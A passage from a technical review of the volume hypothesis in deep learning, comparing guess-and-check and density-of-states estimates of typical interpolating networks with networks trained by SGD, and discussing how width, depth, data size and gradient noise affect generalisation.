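The reason is that weights between −1 and 1 are very large for this network. Kaiming initialisation gives the weights of a unit with n inputs a variance of 2/n, while the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] has a variance of 1/3, so the uniform weights are typically larger by a factor of √(n/6). These factors multiply across LeNet's five layers, whose units have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 inputs, so the network's outputs are about 1,100 times as large if we ignore the biases.

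Large outputs cause the gradient to vanish as soon as the training images are classified correctly. If z is the amount by which the correct output exceeds the other one, the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^z)

An image with z = 0.02 under Kaiming initialisation contributes a factor of almost 1/2 to the gradient, so SGD keeps pushing the outputs apart. With outputs 1,100 times as large, z is about 22 and the factor is around 3 × 10^−10. Larger weights also make the output more sensitive to changes in each weight, but not nearly enough to compensate. SGD still corrects misclassified images, then practically stops, leaving the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, close to some of the training images.

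The threshold unit also gave different results when training stopped at the first fit and when it continued. The difference is much larger here, with an average test error of 16.4% in one case and 3.7% in the other. Rescaling the weights leaves the posterior almost unchanged, so the posterior cannot match both results.

SGD's advantage does not seem to come entirely from its lower loss. Peleg and Hein compared guessed networks with networks trained by properly initialised SGD for a single pass through the data, when the two had similar normalised losses. The SGD networks were still more accurate, both on average and within the same loss bin.

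They also ran SGD from 500 networks found by guess and check, which already made no errors on the training set. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and almost every network improved. The final networks had about the same range of accuracies and losses as networks trained from ordinary starting weights, so SGD had moved the networks away from the solutions that are typical by volume.

This test depends on continuing to train after a network first fits the data. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training once a network made no errors, and under that rule all 500 runs would have ended where they began. The test therefore shows that continued training departs from the posterior, but not how close SGD is to the posterior when it first fits the data.

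Peleg and Hein concluded that functions that generalise as well as SGD's occupy only a small part of the parameter volume that fits these 16 images. Whether this refutes the volume hypothesis depends on what counts as a good solution. Random networks that fit the data reach an error of 17.2% without an optimiser, much better than the 50% expected by chance. But SGD's error is less than a quarter of that 17.2%, so it is hard to call its contribution secondary here.

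### Width and the choice of normalisation

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guessing works better in wider networks, but Peleg and Hein found that this conclusion depends on how one normalises the loss.

Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two outputs on an image x. The earlier normalisation divides g(x) by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where a Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which g can change as the image changes:

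g(x) / max_z ‖∇g(z)‖

where the maximum runs over all the training and test images z. With the true Lipschitz constant, the size of this ratio would be a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary. The estimate can be too small, so the ratio is only a guide to that distance.

The two normalisations differ more as networks get wider. If a layer stretches k independent directions equally, its Frobenius norm is √k times the stretching factor. The old method therefore divides by an extra factor of 2 when k is 4 and 10 when k is 100. Over four such layers, the two cases differ by a factor of 625, even if both networks' decision boundaries are equally far from the images. A wide network may therefore need a boundary much further from the training images to land in the same loss bin as a narrow one, so comparing networks within a bin can select unusually good wide networks.

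The accuracy of guessed networks in a fixed loss bin rose with width under the old normalisation, as Chiang and colleagues had found, but fell under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all the networks that fitted the data, which requires no normalisation.

They measured this average for LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks, whose extra connections skip over some layers. For each training set size and method, they collected 100 networks that fitted the data, and repeated this with four sets of training images. The LeNets for MNIST had between 269 and 43,746 parameters.

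SGD consistently improved with width, whereas guessing stayed about the same, apart from a small improvement among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random network fitted the data also hardly changed. We would expect guessing to behave this way if the prior over functions is already close to its infinite-width limit, though the experiments did not test that explanation. The wider networks trained with SGD also had decision boundaries further from the training images, an effect known as margin maximisation.

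The narrowest LeNet could represent good solutions too. When trained on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it fitted all of them and generalised well. Such solutions must also fit any smaller training set drawn from those 400 images, but SGD did not find them when it trained the narrow network on less data.

### Depth hurts both methods

To study depth, Peleg and Hein started with a narrow five-layer LeNet and repeatedly removed the largest layer. The shallowest version for MNIST had two layers and 198 parameters, compared with 4,753 in the deepest. Guessing was less accurate in deeper networks on every task. SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed level, depending on the data and architecture. In a LeNet, it stayed level on the easy task of telling 0 from 7 but fell on harder pairs such as 3 and 5.

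Because depth affected both methods similarly, Peleg and Hein attributed the harm to the architecture. They limited this claim to small training sets and noted that deep networks often do well with enough data. Removing a layer also changes the number of parameters and the inputs to the next layer, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of depth.

Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance, which Peleg and Hein took as a sign that random deep networks compute more complex functions. But an architecture that often gives every image the same label would also rarely fit a training set with equal numbers of both classes, so the low chance of a fit is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

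### A guarantee for guessing

The experiments used too few images to show how well guessing works on larger tasks, but *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that limits the average number of guesses for training sets of any size. It assumes that some target function labels all the images correctly and that a random network computes this function with probability p, which is the target's prior, P(f), in the earlier notation. The target always fits the training set, so P(S) is at least p, and the average number of guesses is at most 1/p.

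Imagine that we write down the whole sequence of random guesses before we see any training data. Guess and check returns the first function in this list that fits. The chance that the target is missing from the first t entries is

(1 − p)^t ≤ e^(−pt)

A list of length t = ln(1/δ)/p therefore contains the target with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the search ends within the list, because the target fits any training data we draw.

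Now take a function in the list that gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of all images. The chance that it fits m random training examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are t functions in the list, so the chance that any bad one fits is at most te^(−εm). Setting this to δ and solving for ε gives an error of about

[ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / m

plus a much smaller term, ln ln(1/δ)/m. The number of parameters does not appear, because the search only ever considers about 1/p functions, and the error depends on the logarithm of that number. With exact constants, Buzaglo and colleagues proved that the error is below

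ε = [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / m

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that p is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/5.

Suppose p is 10^−100, m is 10,000 and δ is 1%. Then ln(1/p) is about 230 and the other term about 16, so the error is below 246/10,000, or 2.5%. The search could take up to 10^100 guesses on average, far too many to carry out, but 10,000 examples are enough to make its result accurate.

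The same formula is useless for 16 images. With δ at 5%, the term without p alone gives an error of 69%, which is worse than assigning labels at random. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the weak performance of guessing in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

The bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, described earlier, uses P(S) where this one uses p. Bounds of that kind usually control the average error over the posterior, whereas Buzaglo and colleagues control the error of a single random network. They also bound the share of the fitting volume that belongs to bad functions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, functions with an error of at least ε make up less than a fraction δ of this volume, where

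δ = 2e^(−(εm − ln(1/p))/6)

For p = 10^−100 and m = 10,000, functions with at least 5% error have less than 6 × 10^−20 of the volume. An optimiser would have to favour them over the others by an average factor of more than 10^19 to reach them half the time. This supports the argument that volume can outweigh an optimiser's biases. The bound covers the combined volume of these functions, so it holds however many of them there are. Buzaglo and colleagues note that an algorithm that generalises badly must strongly favour this tiny set, but they do not settle when practical training might do so.

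### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The guarantee is only useful if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that p can be much larger than a count of parameters suggests, because many parameter settings give the same function.

They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the target function. The student is a wider network of the same depth, with random weights. Each weight can take only Q values, including zero, as on a computer with limited precision, and all Q values are equally likely. The activation function must also map zero to zero, as ReLU does.

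The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and those units ignore all the others. Ignoring a unit requires only that the weights from it to the copied units be zero. The weights into the surplus units can take any value. If the teacher has d*_l units in layer l and the student has d_l, counting the fixed weights and biases gives

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ_l (d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l)

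where layer 0 is the input, which has the same size in both networks. The products of two student widths, which dominate the total number of parameters, are absent.

Suppose a teacher network has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output, a student network has hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and each weight has 16 possible values. The student has about a million parameters, and a bound that counts all their possible settings requires about 28 million examples to guarantee an error below 10%. Only 11,221 of those parameters need fixed values to reproduce the teacher, which reduces the number of examples needed to about 311,000.

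The bound improves again if each unit has an extra parameter that multiplies its weighted input, similar to the scaling that many practical networks use. Setting this parameter and the unit's bias to zero switches the unit off, whatever its other weights are. The formula becomes

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ_l (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l)

and the requirement in the example falls to about 120,000 examples. The student's width now enters only in proportion, not multiplied by the width of another layer. Buzaglo and colleagues proved similar results for convolutional networks and for two-layer networks with continuous weights. In the continuous case they replaced the limited precision with an assumption that the training data lie far enough from the teacher's decision boundaries.

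We do not know whether real tasks have teachers this narrow. ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, has a test error of about 30% on the ImageNet photographs. The bound would match that error if there were a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer (a channel is the output of one convolutional filter) and about 241,000 parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues could not check whether such a teacher exists, because standard training might fail to find it. They also counted only one way of embedding the teacher, so the true p may be much larger than their estimate. Guessing itself may therefore not get worse with width, even though the guarantee weakens.

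### Completing a matrix

In some problems, guessing does get worse with width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, in which a network represents a table of numbers as a product of weight matrices,

W = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1

with or without a nonlinear function between them. The training data are measurements of a hidden matrix, such as some of its entries, and the network has to predict the measurements it has not seen. As mentioned earlier, guess and check provably gets worse with width and better with depth in this setting. The work describes the width result as the first standard setting in which guessing is provably inferior to gradient descent, and it confirms the contrast between width and depth in experiments.

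A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show why width can hurt. Suppose that every entry of the hidden matrix is 1 and that we know all the entries except the one at the bottom right. The network has two weight matrices and a hidden layer of width k, with

W_ij = (1/√k) Σ_l a_il b_lj

where all the numbers a_il and b_lj are independent standard Gaussians and l runs from 1 to k.

If k is 1, each entry of W is a product a_i b_j, so W has rank one and its rows are multiples of each other. The two diagonal entries then have the same product as the two off-diagonal entries, so W₂₂ must equal W₁₂W₂₁/W₁₁. Any guess that fits the three known entries exactly therefore also has the correct fourth entry.

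As k grows, the entries become jointly Gaussian, like the outputs of any very wide network. Entries in the same row share the factors a_il, but they are uncorrelated because the factors b_lj are independent and have mean zero. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so in the limit the three known entries carry no information about the fourth. A guess that fits the known entries gets within 0.2 of the fourth entry's correct value about 10% of the time, as often as a guess that ignores them.

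Depth has the opposite effect because long products of random matrices approach rank one. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches space in different directions, and each additional random layer tends to increase the ratio of the product's largest singular value to its next largest. For 2×2 layers with independent Gaussian weights, the smaller singular value halves relative to the larger one with each layer, on average over a long product. After 30 layers it is typically around a billionth of the larger one, though the ratio varies widely between products. If the weights are scaled so that the product keeps a reasonable size, a guess that fits the three known entries must then have a fourth entry very close to 1.

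In wider layers the singular values separate much more slowly. With 100 units per layer, the second singular value takes about 200 layers to shrink by a factor of 2.7 relative to the first. Guessing therefore works when the network is deep compared with its width.

This preference helps only because the hidden matrix in the example also has rank one. If its diagonal entries were 1 and its off-diagonal entries 0, a deep network that fitted the three known entries would predict 0 for the fourth, when the correct value is 1. Gradient descent from small starting weights often finds low-rank solutions in wide factorisations too, which gives it an advantage over guessing when the target has low rank.

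### Why the results on width and depth differ

The matrix proofs appear to contradict the image experiments, where width made little difference to guessing and depth made it worse. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found a third pattern in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They studied ten-class image tasks using convolutional networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, and estimated the test accuracy at which most of the fitting volume lies.

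| Work | Task | Guessing in wider networks | Guessing in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two-class images | Little change | Worse |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten-class images | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three, worse in three |

The infinite-width limit suggests an explanation for the effect of width. In the matrix example, that limit removes every connection between known and unknown entries. In an image classifier, outputs on similar images remain correlated at any width, as in the earlier Gaussian process example. Extra width should therefore ruin guessing only if the prior of a very wide network contains no useful information about the task.

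The depth results are harder to reconcile. In a linear matrix factorisation, depth favours low rank, which suits a low-rank target. In a ReLU classifier, depth changes the prior in other ways, and nobody has shown that these changes suit the labels of photographs. Pakman and colleagues suspect that their results differ from Peleg and Hein's because of the particular networks and datasets used. They also found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

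### Equal accuracy and different functions

Even if guessing and SGD reached the same average accuracy on some task, this would show that the architecture's prior is sufficient for that accuracy, but not that SGD samples from the posterior. With the large starting weights, both methods misclassified roughly 17% of the 2,008 test images, and there are more than 10^390 ways to choose which images those are. One method could fail mostly on untidy zeros and the other on untidy sevens, and their average accuracies would still match.

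The guarantee for guessing has the same limitation, because a random network and an SGD network can both have errors below 2.5% without making any of the same mistakes.

If the two distributions over functions were the same, their average accuracies would be too, so the gap between 82.8% and 96.3% shows that networks fully trained on those 16 images do not follow the posterior. A match would have been weaker evidence, because different distributions can have the same average.

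## Estimating volumes for larger training sets

Guess and check fails beyond a few dozen images because a single draw is very unlikely to hit the target. Physicists have the same difficulty when counting the arrangements of a material's atoms that have unusually low energy. In 2001, Wang and Landau published an algorithm that moves between common and rare arrangements in small steps and estimates the ratio of their numbers along the way, so it doesn't have to find the rarest ones by chance.

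For a neural network, the quantity to estimate is the density of states g(A,Q), the parameter volume of all networks that correctly classify A training images and Q test images. Physicists call its logarithm the entropy. When A is at its maximum, the value of Q where g peaks shows how well a typical interpolating network performs on the test set, which is what guess and check measures on tiny tasks.

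### A unit with eight settings

A single unit with three weights, each either −1 or 1, has eight settings, so we can count g by hand. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. The training set is the input (1,1,1), and the test set is (1,1,−1), (1,−1,1) and (−1,1,1). All four inputs have label 1.

The four settings with at least two positive weights fit the training example. The unit also labels all three test inputs correctly if every weight is positive, but only one of them if one weight is negative. The other four settings are these four with all the signs reversed, which reverses every output.

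| Training examples correct, A | Test examples correct, Q | Settings, g(A,Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A typical unit that fits the training data therefore fails on two of the three test inputs, although a perfect setting exists. Counting settings like this soon becomes impossible as the number of weights grows. A network with 100 two-valued weights has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024, *Density of states in neural networks*).

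### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Suppose we already knew g. We could then run a random walk that visits each setting with a probability proportional to 1/g(A,Q), and it would spend the same amount of time at every pair of scores, however rare. The algorithm runs this walk with a guess for g and uses the uneven visits to correct the guess. It starts with g = 1 everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a small change, such as flipping the signs of a few randomly chosen weights.
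2. Compute A and Q for the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the current estimates for the old and new scores. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply the estimate for the scores of the network now held by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and add one to the count of visits to those scores.
5. When the histogram of visits is nearly flat, for instance when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average count, set all the counts back to zero and replace f by its square root. Stop when f is very close to 1.

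Step 4 makes the walk less likely to return to scores it has already visited often. Scores that many networks share are proposed often, so their estimates have to grow large before the walk visits all scores about equally. By then the estimates are in roughly the right proportions, and the smaller values of f refine them.

The three-weight unit shows why the acceptance rule works. Suppose the estimates have reached the correct values and each proposal flips one weight. From the perfect setting, every flip leads to one of the three settings with Q = 1, and the rule accepts it with probability 1/3. From any of those three, only one of the three possible flips leads to the perfect setting, and the rule always accepts it. The chance of crossing is therefore 1/3 per step in either direction, so the walk spends as much time at the perfect setting as at the other three combined. If the rule accepted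 every move, the walk would spend only a third as much time at the perfect setting as at those three combined.

The results are ratios of volumes. Converting them into shares of parameter space requires covering the full range of scores, so that the counts add up to the known number of settings.

Mele and colleagues used the algorithm to count two-valued networks by their training errors alone. On artificial data made of two well-separated clouds of points, most settings of a single unit labelled almost everything correctly or almost everything incorrectly. Swapping some of the labels moved the most common error rates back towards 50%. The volume that fits a training set therefore depends heavily on the data's structure. Without test scores, these counts don't show whether the networks that fit the training set generalise.

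### Typical networks that outperform trained ones

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, added test accuracy. The task was to classify points from two interleaved spirals, with 40 points for training. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, and between 116 and 258 parameters. Their weights were continuous, and Zhang restricted them to a box around zero to keep the volumes finite.

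Zhang also trained 100 networks of each type with Adam and compared their average test accuracy with that of typical networks at the same training loss. The typical networks were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points. For example, trained networks with three layers of six units averaged 71% after 2,000 passes through the data, while typical ones averaged 83%. With four layers of eight units and 5,000 passes, the averages were 78% and 87%.

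Random changes to the weights become inefficient in larger networks, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used a version of the algorithm based on molecular dynamics. It treats each parameter as the position of a particle and moves the particles according to

d²θ/dt² = −∇S(ln L, Q)

where S is the running estimate of the entropy at the current training loss L and test accuracy Q. The force pushes the network away from combinations that it has visited often. Computing it requires the gradient of the training loss and of a smoothed version of the test accuracy. The use of test labels does no harm here, because the purpose is to measure volumes and not to train a network.

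Yang and colleagues used this method to study networks of up to a million parameters on four tasks: arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling. In the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026, they report that high-volume networks generally did better than those found by conventional training such as SGD, which they call the high-entropy advantage. On MNIST, typical networks had a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with about 68% for networks trained with SGD. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), Zhang, Shang and colleagues found a much larger advantage in small transformers that grok.

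These results support the volume hypothesis's claim that good solutions fill most of the volume at low training loss, which can explain why a typical network generalises in these experiments. They count against its claim that SGD picks networks in proportion to that volume. If it did, its accuracy would match that of the typical network, but on MNIST it was eight points lower. SGD therefore had a harmful bias of its own here, and volume cannot explain which networks it finds.

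The comparison at equal loss also leaves out the effect of requiring a low loss in the first place. A network can classify every training example correctly and still have a fairly high loss if its outputs barely favour the right labels. When the weights are confined to a box, a network cannot lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its outputs, so a very low loss requires a function that separates the training examples clearly. Typical networks at low loss are therefore not typical of all the networks that fit the data. In Zhang's experiments, typical accuracy rose as the loss fell. For networks with three layers of eight units, it was 85% at a loss of 0.077 and 87% at 0.016.

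The posterior P_B(f|S) has no such requirement, and most of the networks it includes may have a higher loss than SGD reaches. Comparing networks at a fixed loss, as Chiang and colleagues did with loss bins for guess and check, leaves out any effect SGD has by reaching a lower loss.

SGD's score of 68% on MNIST may also be a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues trained on 250 images, while Pakman and colleagues reached 83.2% with 300, using gradient training on a network whose weights could only be −1 or 1. The networks differ, so this does not prove that Yang's SGD runs were poorly tuned, and Pakman and colleagues describe those runs as highly optimised. But the quality of the baseline matters, because the match between guessing and SGD that Chiang and colleagues reported turned out to depend on starting weights that stalled SGD.

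Typical networks had a greater advantage over trained ones when the networks were narrow, and in one of Yang's examples the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. Either typical networks get worse with width or trained ones get better. Zhang's spiral experiments suggest that typical networks get worse. Among networks with no training errors, typical test accuracy fell with width and rose with depth. Zhang called the effect of width counter-intuitive and had no explanation for it. Peleg and Hein's results suggest instead that trained networks get better, because SGD improved with width while guessing stayed about the same. Under either explanation, the finding that typical networks do better than those trained with SGD applies least to wide networks, which are the ones most people use.

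### Two-valued networks with up to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues wanted to explain why volume estimates favoured typical networks when guess and check had favoured SGD. They suspected that the amount of data decides the outcome, because Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images. To test this, they estimated g(A,Q) for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with equal numbers from each of ten classes. The images came from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

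The base network had one convolutional layer with six filters, max-pooling, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs. It had 75,958 weights, each with two possible values, so there were about 10^22,866 possible networks. A deeper version added a second convolutional layer and had 76,282 weights. A wider version had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

To make the computation feasible, the team considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-percentage-point range, which they chose by trial and error to include the peak. They divided this range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let walks in neighbouring windows swap networks. Each proposal usually flipped three to nine weights, and the walks continued until ln f fell from 1 to 2^−17. For the base network and 300 MNIST images, each walk took 412 million steps over 274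 hours.

For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only its sign to compute the outputs and the gradient. It then applies the update to the real-valued copy, so a weight flips only after enough small updates have pushed the copy across zero. They used Adam for the updates, with either the full training set or a small batch at each step.

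The table gives the results for the base network with full-batch training. The last column is the error rate of typical networks divided by that of trained ones.

| Data | Training images | Typical network | Trained network | Gap, points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
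| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

Even with 30 images, typical networks were much more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing labels, so the architecture alone contributes a good deal. Trained networks were more accurate still in every case. Typical networks with 600 images were less accurate than trained networks with only 300, and this also held for the deeper and wider versions on both datasets.

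### Whether the optimiser's advantage fades

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally diminishes as the training set grows. In percentage points, that is mostly right. Here are the gaps for all the networks, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in that order:

| Data and network | Gap with full-batch training | Gap with small batches |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
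| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

All twelve gaps shrink between 30 and 300 images, but four grow between 300 and 600. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, is for the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch training. It may be noise, because the accuracy of those trained networks has a stated uncertainty of 5.8 points at 300 images and 4.3 at 600. The other three increases are about a point or less and may also be noise.

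A gap in percentage points has to shrink eventually if both methods approach perfect accuracy. Suppose that typical networks make twice as many errors as trained ones at every training set size. When the error rates are 60% and 30%, the gap is 30 points, and when they are 6% and 3%, it is three points, although the optimiser still halves the number of errors. The ratio of error rates does not have this problem, and by this measure the optimiser's advantage on MNIST grew with more data, even though the gap shrank. The ratio rises from 1.73 to 2.17 for the base network with full-batch training, from 1.57 to 1.87 for the deeper network, and from 1.71 to 2.08 for the wider one.

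On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.66 to 1.39 for the base network, from 1.46 to 1.19 for the deeper one and from 1.72 to 1.56 for the wider one. Part of this decline comes from the trained base and deeper networks, which stopped improving. When the training set doubled from 300 to 600 images, the accuracy of the trained base network went from 76.5% to 76.4% and that of the deeper one fell from 72.8% to 71.0%, while their typical counterparts gained 5.2 and 4.1 points. If the trained base network had improved by as much as it did on MNIST, the gap would have stayed at about 14 points. Adding correctly labelled data should not normally make a well-trained network worse, so the training method may not have been working well.

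The result also depends on the batch size. With small batches, the ratio for the base network on MNIST falls from 1.62 to 1.37, whereas with full batches it rises. The volumes are identical in the two comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from the training. Full-batch training was more accurate in 16 of the 18 cases, and the small-batch results often varied widely. A shrinking advantage could therefore mean that volume has become the main factor, or that a particular way of training gets worse relative to what is possible.

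### Accuracy gaps and volume ratios

Even a shrinking gap in accuracy would not show that the optimiser's bias is getting weaker. The size of that bias depends on how much less volume the more accurate networks have, because training has to overcome that difference to reach them. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak of ln g became sharper with more data for every network and dataset. Near a peak, the curve is roughly a parabola, so the drop in log volume at a distance Δ from the peak is

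ln g(peak) − ln g(peak + Δ) ≈ cΔ²/2

where c is the curvature. For the base network on MNIST, Δ fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points, which cuts Δ² by a factor of five. If the curvature rose more than fivefold over the same range, the trained networks with 600 images were in a smaller share of the fitting volume than those with 30, and the optimiser's bias had grown stronger.

We cannot tell from the experiments which happened. The estimates covered a ten-point range of test accuracies that included the peak. The trained base networks on MNIST were more than 13 points above the peak, so they always lay outside that range. A parabola is also unlikely to hold that far from the peak. Measuring the bias would require extending the range up to the accuracy of the trained networks.

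### Data size and the conflict between the experiments

The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the earlier disagreement. If it did, typical networks should do badly with few examples and catch up with many. But they were about eight points ahead of SGD with Yang's 250 MNIST training images and 16.6 points behind full-batch training with 300 examples, Pakman's middle size. Typical networks also did better on Zhang's spiral task, which had 40 training points, close to the sizes that Peleg and Hein used.

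Something other than data size must therefore matter, and an obvious candidate is the choice of networks to compare. Zhang and Yang compared typical and trained networks at the same low training loss, whereas Pakman, like Peleg and Hein, accepted any network with no training errors. Accepting any such network includes many that only just fit the data, which we would expect to lower the typical accuracy. The two groups also used different tasks, architectures and training methods, so this explanation needs a direct test. One could take a single network and dataset, estimate the typical accuracy at zero errors and at SGD's loss, and see whether the choice changes which is more accurate, the typical network or the trained one.

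### Two-valued weights and small training sets

Restricting the weights to −1 and 1 makes the density of states a simple count, but it changes both the volumes and the training being compared. Two-valued weights can only flip, so they cannot keep growing after the network fits the data, as continuous weights can in the threshold unit. Pakman's experiments therefore do not show how the bias of ordinary training towards large margins changes with the amount of data.

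The volumes may differ as well. Buzaglo and colleagues' argument relies on zero weights to switch off surplus units, which Pakman's networks don't have. Surplus units can still cancel each other out, but this restricts more weights, so simple functions may have a smaller share of the volume than in an ordinary network. In that case, typical two-valued networks would generalise worse than typical continuous ones, and the gap would overstate the optimiser's contribution.

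Pakman and colleagues also trained only with BinaryConnect and Adam, at a single learning rate. Accuracy stalled on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that better settings might widen the gap. Ordinary SGD on continuous weights could behave differently.

The largest training set had 600 images, which is 1% of MNIST. If the gap for the base network kept falling at its average rate between 30 and 600 images, a power law with an exponent of about −0.27, it would still be about four percentage points at 60,000 images. Ordinary networks trained on that many images misclassify only about 2% of the test images, so a typical network would make about three times as many errors. Three data points are far too few to trust this extrapolation, and extending the measurements takes a lot of computation. The wider network already needed 645 hours for 600 MNIST images, and each step requires a pass through the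 full test set of 10,000 images as well as the training set.

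## Preferences that the optimiser adds

Trained networks are sometimes more and sometimes less accurate than typical networks that fit the same data, so training must have preferences that parameter volume does not explain. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent in very small steps with equal noise in all directions, is a useful baseline because it lacks such preferences. It eventually reaches the Boltzmann distribution described earlier, with density proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T) for noise of strength T, so two regions with the same loss receive probability in proportion to their volumes. Ordinary training has a different kind of noise, takes larger steps and stops sooner, and each of these differences can change the result.

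### A bowl with two curvatures

The two-parameter loss L = (x² + 4y²)/2 has curvature 1 along x and 4 along y. In the Langevin equilibrium at temperature T, x has variance T and y has variance T/4, so the distribution is twice as wide along x as along y, which matches the shape of the low-loss region.

Without the noise, gradient descent in very small steps has multiplied x by e^(−t) and y by e^(−4t) by time t. If the starting points follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in both directions, the variances of x and y at time 1 are e^(−2), about 0.14, and e^(−8), about 0.0003. Their ratio is roughly 400, and it keeps growing as training continues.

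Minibatch noise gives yet another answer. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the equilibrium of SGD with a constant learning rate η and batches of B examples:

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) C

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters, A is the Hessian and C is the covariance of the gradient across examples. If the noise acts independently along the two axes of the bowl, the variance along each axis is proportional to noise divided by curvature. Equal noise along both axes gives the Langevin ratio of 4. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the two cancel and the ratio is 1.

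Gradient noise can realistically be strongest where the loss curves most. With squared error, the gradient from one example is its residual (the remaining error) times the gradient of the network's output. Near a good fit, the curvature comes from the same output gradients, so noise and curvature are largest in the same places if the residuals are of similar size.

| Procedure | Variance of x divided by variance of y |
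|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics, equilibrium | 4 |
| Gradient descent without noise, time 1 | about 400 |
| SGD, equal noise in both directions | 4 |
| SGD, noise proportional to curvature | 1 |
| SGD, noise proportional to squared curvature | 1/4 |

Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD to sample a posterior with little computation, and they showed that multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance restores the ratio of 4. The derivation assumes Gaussian noise that stays constant near the minimum, small steps, and a bowl with no flat directions. These assumptions hold less well for interpolating networks, because when a network fits every example exactly under squared error, all the residuals are zero and the noise disappears.

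A distorted distribution inside one bowl refutes only the strong version of the volume hypothesis, because P_OPT(f|S) depends on how likely training is to end in each bowl. Mandt and colleagues say little about this. They note that their assumptions often fail early in training, when SGD is still approaching a minimum, and that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier.

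### Directions that never settle

Large networks have many directions in which the loss barely changes, and these contribute most to a region's volume. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) argue that SGD has no equilibrium in these directions. They start from the actual update and treat each minibatch as a slightly different loss landscape, so both the slope and the curvature fluctuate from step to step.

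One of their examples shows how the usual Langevin approximation can fail because it leaves out a term of the same order as the noise it keeps. Suppose the average curvature is 1, its variance across minibatches is 1.5 and the learning rate is 1. The approximation predicts that the parameter's variance settles at twice the variance of the gradient noise. In real SGD, each step multiplies the parameter's variance by 1.5 and adds more noise, so the variance grows exponentially.

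With smaller steps, the behaviour depends on the curvature h. In sharp directions the variance levels off, at nearly the same value for all of them, as in the fourth row of the table. In nearly flat directions it grows in proportion to the number of steps n:

variance ≈ γη²n(h + ε)

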